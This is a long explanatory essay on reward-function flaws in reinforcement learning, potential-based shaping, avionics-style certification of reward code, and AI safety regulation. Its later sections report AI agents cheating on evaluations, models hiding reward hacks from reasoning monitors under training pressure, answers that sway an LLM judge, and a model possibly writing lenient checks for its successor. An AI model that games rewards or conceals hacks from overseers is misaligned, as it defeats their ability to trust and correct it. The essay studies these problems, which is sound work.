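Every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum equals the starting distance minus the final distance. The starting distance is 10 and the final distance cannot be negative, so the sum is at most 10. Going back and forth for 100 steps now earns 0, and going straight to the goal still earns 30.

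To prove this by induction, a model checker needs an extra invariant, as it did for the alarm. The invariant has to rule out states that no real run reaches, such as a total of 10 with the robot still 5 m from the goal:

total + distance = 10.

The invariant holds at the start, when the total is 0 and the distance is 10. If the robot moves 1 m closer, the total rises by 1 and the distance falls by 1. If it moves 1 m away, the opposite happens. With the `max`, a step away increases the distance but leaves the total unchanged, so the invariant fails.

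The equation holds exactly in Kind 2, which treats `real` values as mathematical real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding could push the total slightly above 10. The programmer can allow a small margin or measure distances in whole millimetres.

The proof also depends on the fixed step length. If steps vary in duration and the code still divides by the elapsed time, a robot earns 2 points for moving forward 1 m in half a second but loses only half a point for then moving back 1 m in two seconds. Each round trip earns 1.5 points even without the `max`. The division that the programmer added for fairness would reintroduce the fault, so the final version should omit it.

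### Potential-based shaping

The corrected formula is close to a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied in 1999 for adding rewards that guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. In one of their examples, a learner had to ride a bicycle to a goal. If it earned a bonus for progress, it could ride in circles and collect the bonus without ever arriving.

Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

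F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, usually slightly less than 1, by which a reward loses value for each step the learner has to wait. A reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much. The discounted sum of F over a run telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever path the learner took. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the order of the other policies also stays the same.

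For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward is the previous distance minus 0.99 times the current one. This table gives the discounted total for three kinds of behaviour, including the 20 points at the goal, counting from the first move and with no time limit:

| Progress reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever | Standing still for ever |
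|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, previous − current) | 27.8 | 50.3 | 0 |
| previous − current | 27.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| previous − 0.99 × current | 28.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Discounting alone does not fix the original formula, since going back and forth is still worth almost twice as much as reaching the goal. In the last row, the robot earns 0.1 points a step for standing still 10 m away, but all three totals include the same 10 points. Subtracting them leaves 18.3, 0 and 0, which is what the robot would earn from the goal alone.

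The middle row has no such guarantee. Without the factor of 0.99, the formula in effect slightly penalizes each step spent far from the goal. A robot might then choose a slightly longer route because that route stays closer to the goal. If γ is exactly 1, the middle and last formulas are the same.

### What happened in training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. One of their bonuses was the robot's original formula with the distance rescaled. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every test. When the researchers changed only the form of the bonus, making it potential-based with the same straight-line distance, agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests with the wall and 61% with the lava.

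The potential-based form also had problems. The potential has to be zero where a run ends, including when the robot steps into lava. For a robot 5 m from the goal, falling into a pit would earn 5 points at once, whereas a 1 m step towards the goal would earn 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04. Over a whole run the pit offers no advantage, because the shaping gives every run that ends the same discounted total. But a learner early in training has not yet learned this. In the lava task, the agents died in 53% of early training runs with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

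The theorem also does not guarantee that a learner will find the best behaviour. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles. It sped up learning in the lava task, but when they narrowed the agent's view in the wall task, three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned. They suspected that the small reward for standing still was causing this, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

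### Making the form a language rule

A reward language could have the potential-based form built in. Programmers would write only Φ, and the framework would compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set the potential to zero at the end of a run. A badly chosen Φ could still slow down learning or increase early deaths, but it could not make going in circles the best plan.

For this to work, Φ must be a fixed function of the state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that don't change over time. If Φ read a global variable that another part of the program updated, the same state could have different potentials at different times, and the terms might no longer cancel. Rule 1 and SPARK's `Global => null` both prevent this, so a restriction meant to make code readable also enforces a condition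 of the theorem.

Reward code written by language models usually lacks this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says that its generated rewards did not have to follow the potential-based form, so they carried no such guarantee. It warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route an agent learns to take.

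### What made the flaw checkable

None of the three disciplines revealed that the robot could earn points by going back and forth, but they made the 10-point limit easier to check once someone had written it down. In the original Python, even the corrected formula could exceed the limit, because a run that inherited a distance of 15 m and reached the goal would earn 15 points for progress. A checker would also have to consider every function that might change `previous`.

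In Lustre, `previous` has one equation and the observer needs only two more. In SPARK, a programmer could state and prove the invariant in the loop that runs the simulation. The Python rule list has no prover, but the function now depends only on its arguments, so a test can generate thousands of random walks and add up the rewards. Most walks of 100 steps would break the limit.

The reward code doesn't contain the limit, so somebody had to ask how much progress was possible in one run. Programmers would have to consider this question if a directive in the rule list required them to state the most that each term can add to the reward in one run. A tool could check that the statement exists, but a programmer could comply by writing "no limit".

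## Which certification arguments hold when a learner optimises against the code

A flight computer gets its inputs from wind, sensors and pilots, and none of these adapts to exploit a fault in the program. Reward code gets its inputs from a learner, and training makes the learner more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Some certification arguments hold wherever the inputs come from, but others assume that future inputs will resemble past ones.

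### Proofs and their assumptions

SPARK's proof that the robot's reward lies between 0 and 220 covers every combination of valid inputs, so it holds however often each one occurs. A language with no undefined behaviour has the same advantage, which matters more for reward code than for aircraft software. A C program that shifts a 32-bit value by a sensor count may run for decades without the count reaching 32, where the shift is undefined in C. If a count of 32 happened to produce a high reward, training would move the learner towards it.

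Training can also produce inputs that violate a proof's assumptions. The SPARK function assumes distances between 0 and 100 m, but a simulator with faulty physics might throw a robot 500 m when its foot sinks into the floor. Programmers therefore have to check such assumptions while the program runs and decide what reward to return when a check fails. Reward code must return a value even then, whereas a flight computer with a bad reading can switch to another sensor or hand control to the pilot.

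Suppose a robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the goal, which takes 30 seconds. If a failed check simply ends the run, a robot that breaks the simulator after 2 seconds scores −2 instead of −30, and training will teach it to break the simulator. Scoring errors as 0 is safe only if no valid run can score less than 0. Discarding failed runs removes falls from the training data if the robot can trigger an error whenever it is about to fall. It is safer to give a failed run a total no higher than the lowest any valid run can get, which the programmer can calculate only if the reward has a known range.

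### A fault that one run in a million finds

Tests can achieve full MC/DC on the arithmetic grader without revealing that it accepts "nan". One right answer and one wrong answer are enough, because together they execute every line and make the grader's only comparison evaluate to both true and false.

Random testing may not help much either. Suppose a fault in a robot's reward code gives a huge score, and a robot moving at random triggers it once in a million runs. A tester who tries 100,000 random runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. But if training doubles the odds of triggering the fault each time the robot does so, the robot needs on average a million runs to find the fault, another half a million to trigger it again, then a quarter of a million, and so on.

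| Times triggered | Average runs so far | Chance in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1.00 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 | 1.94 million | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 million | 1 in 980 |
| 20 | 2.00 million | 51% |
| 27 | 2.00 million | 99.3% |

Half the time passes before the first accident. With 4,000 simulated robots and runs of 20 seconds, the whole process would take less than three hours even at real-time speed. The doubling is an invented figure, and real training is less orderly. A learner may settle into good behaviour before it encounters the fault.

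Service history has the same weakness. DO-178C lets developers cite a product's record if the earlier use resembles the planned one. If a program has run *n* times without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so five million clean runs give a bound of 0.6 in a million. That bound holds only for runs of the same kind, but every training step changes the kind of input the program receives, and a new model changes it more. In the audit of coding tasks described earlier, the newer of two models got wrong code past the same tests more than twice as often.

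A short trial training run tests reward code better than random inputs do because it searches for high reward, as the real learner will. Someone still has to judge the high-scoring behaviour by something other than the reward, and a trial that finds no flaws is only weak evidence that a stronger learner will find none.

### Models that game their grading

This is a practical concern with current models. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Average rates over 25 scenarios run from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability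 evaluations.

These tests measure finished models, not learners still in training, so they are indirect evidence about any particular piece of reward code. They show that many models take a shortcut when a task leaves one open. Learning to take shortcuts may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

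A reviewer who relies on a learner's written reasoning can wrongly conclude that reward hacking is falling if training also puts pressure on that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with such pressure, which was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while the model wrote about it much less. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

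### Time limits

Most reward code can use a time-out instead of a worst-case execution time in microseconds, because a late reward only delays training, whereas a flight computer that misses a deadline may lose control of the aircraft. The exception is reward code that shares a processor with the controller of a physical robot that learns as it moves.

Loop bounds are still worth having, partly because they save money. If a grader takes 1 second on 99% of answers but runs until a two-minute limit on the other 1%, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 120 = 2.19 seconds, so that 1% more than doubles the average grading time. A limit in seconds can also make scores inconsistent, because an answer that passes on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. A limit on the number of loop passes gives the same result everywhere. With either limit, a time-out must not score better than an ordinary failure,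 or training will favour answers that stall the grader.

### Qualifying a chain of tools

A robot's reward depends on a physics simulator, a numerical library, a compiler, a driver and an accelerator such as a graphics processor. If the trained controller went into an aircraft, a fault anywhere in this chain could introduce an error into its software. By the logic of DO-330, the chain would need TQL-1 for a Level A function and TQL-3 for Level C.

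Nobody is likely to manage that soon. TÜV SÜD's certificate for the SCADE code generator covered a single version for five years, while numerical libraries for machine learning often have a new release every few weeks. Accelerators may also add a list of numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, then −100,000,000, then 0.5 gives 0.5. Adding −100,000,000 and 0.5 first gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.5. A reward with a threshold at 0.25 would be given on one run and not on the next.

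Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by checking everything it produces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that this principle extends to AI-based tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Such verification is sometimes feasible for a small trained network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 neurons, but nobody can yet prove such properties for a large language model.

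A partial check would take less work. Engineers could write a slow, simple version of the reward code for an ordinary processor and use it to rescore some of the recorded runs. The highest-scoring runs would be a better choice than a random sample, because training moves towards them. This would expose faults in the compiler, the accelerator or the fast version of the code. It would not expose a simulator fault that produces impossible positions, because both versions would read the same positions.

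### When the reward is the only specification

Avionics reviewers compare each line of code with a requirement written earlier. Reward code often has no such requirement. The weight of 0.001 on effort in the walking robot's reward is typical. An engineer probably tried several values and kept one that produced a decent walk. If the reward code is the only written statement of what the engineer wants, reviewers have no independent specification to compare it with.

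*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a six-stage method for building a safety argument for a learned controller. The method separates the safety requirements from the reward, and engineers set the requirements first. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle has to reach its destination before its energy runs out at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle. The engineers flag the last two requirements because they can conflict with reaching the destination, so the reward will have to trade them off. After the reward is designed and the vehicle trained, an independent team tests it against the requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise developers to assume that the reward indicates little about overall behaviour beyond whether the vehicle is learning.

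Written requirements need review too. The obstacle requirement reads "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that collisions may happen on at most a tenth of missions, but a literal reader could think that a tenth of missions must be collision-free.

Even a reward function that matches its requirements perfectly does not guarantee that the trained system will meet them. For ordinary software, CompCert's theorem connects the meaning of source code to the behaviour of the machine code, but no comparable theorem connects a reward function to the behaviour of the system it trains. A learner may fail to fully learn the rewarded behaviour, or do well in training and behave differently in a new setting. Proofs about reward code therefore establish only which behaviour training rewards, and engineers must test the trained system separately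 to find out how it behaves.

### Rewards with no source code to restrict

Many rewards for language models come from another model. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a network to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds in loops of fixed length, and it could comply with every rule in MISRA C. Compliance would establish almost nothing about what the network rewards, because that depends on billions of learned numbers.

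Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2022 what happens when a learner optimises against such a model. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small model, the large model's score followed roughly

d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the size of the small model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and is back to 0 at *d* = 10, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models put off the decline but did not remove it.

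Developers may also use a language model to judge answers against written criteria. The judge's input then contains both the instructions and the learner's answer, so the answer can include sentences that influence the verdict. The Python rule list banned `eval` because it lets data run as program code, and a model judge has a similar weakness that no coding rule can remove.

Restrictions still help with the code around the judge model. If a reward is 0.9 × tests + 0.1 × judge, and the code rejects any verdict outside the range 0 to 1, a tool can prove that the judge never changes the total by more than 0.1. SPARK developers treat code outside the subset similarly, by limiting what it can affect. The learner may still learn to fool the judge once it passes all the tests, because only the judge's score can then raise its reward.

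### How regulators treat learned components

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that aviation engineers want learned components for tasks that conventional programming handles poorly, such as perception in bad visibility. EASA admits that it is hard to describe how such components behave by refining requirements step by step. Under its draft guidance, developers instead declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work, then show that its training data represents those conditions and that it performs well on new data, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters. EASA calls the declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center object in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems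 in Aviation* (2026) that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from the declared conditions to the evidence about the network.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, including those built by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Reinforcement learning, which uses reward code, appears only in the latest draft of EASA's guidance, which was open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

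The industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International, a US engineering body, and EUROCAE have worked on it together since 2019. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions no more critical than Level C. The Level C limit works only if engineers classify the function correctly, and Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which corresponds to Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue and plans to report by June 2027 on what is missing for it.

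In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety requirements for learned components, on their data, and on the argument that they are safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional. ISO reviews it after three years, and after six at most it must become a full standard or lapse.

### Should developers specify AI objectives formally?

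*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes going much further than checking reward code: developers of powerful AI should produce quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

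Their case rests on the same difference between proof and testing that appears in reward code. Tests sample the behaviour testers thought of, and a capable system can find what they missed, whereas a proof covers all the behaviour the world model can describe. The AI can be huge and opaque as long as the verifier is small, much as Lean's kernel can check a proof without anyone understanding the model that wrote it. The specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, and may only need to rule out particular harms, such as overloading a power line.

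Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues later addressed uncertainty about which world model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they consider keeping many candidate models, weighting each by the evidence, and blocking an action if its chance of causing harm is too high under a sufficiently plausible model, though someone still has to define harm.

Critics doubt that the important cases allow useful models or definitions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything dangerous, for instance, we would need a model of what every sequence might do inside a human body. Errors in the model also weaken the guarantee. If a proof puts the risk of harm at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly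 wrong, we can only conclude that the risk is below about 1%. A learner that optimises against the verifier may make this worse by selecting plans that are safe in the model but harmful in reality.

Many goals are also hard to define. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less graceful. A good backflip was easier to recognise than to define, and the same is probably true of a helpful answer or a fair decision.

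A nearly correct reward definition may not be enough. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if two reward functions rank behaviours differently, and neither scores all behaviours equally, then some change in behaviour raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. This holds when the learner can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether a learner will find the change.

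This result is a stronger objection to maximising a written objective than to enforcing a written limit. A rule that a robot must stay out of a room can be correct and worth proving even though it doesn't define a good robot. Critics have a stronger case when the harm itself is vague, as with manipulation, so the dispute is partly about which harms matter most. For reward code, formal objectives already work when the goal is itself formal, like a Lean theorem. A limit on part of the reward was also enough to expose the robot that earned points for going back and forth.

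### Do AI-written proofs answer the cost objection?

Formal proof has long required too much labour for most software. The proof of the operating system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Reward functions are far shorter, often a few dozen lines, but they change constantly. Eureka produced 16 candidates in every round, and verifying each one by hand would be impractical.

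Language models remove much of this objection. Secunet's agents wrote proofs with a small fraction of the usual human effort, and the prover checked the proofs, so it did not matter that a model had written them. An agent could plausibly prove the range of each new reward function before training starts, for less than the training run costs.

Deciding what to prove still takes a lot of work. The proofs of secunet's encryption program missed a packing mistake because no contract covered it. If a model writes both the contracts and the proofs, it can choose contracts that are easy to satisfy. A model that helps write the reward code for its own successor may have learned to write lenient ones. A person therefore has to read the contracts, and the simulator behind them may contain hundreds of thousands of lines that nobody has specified.
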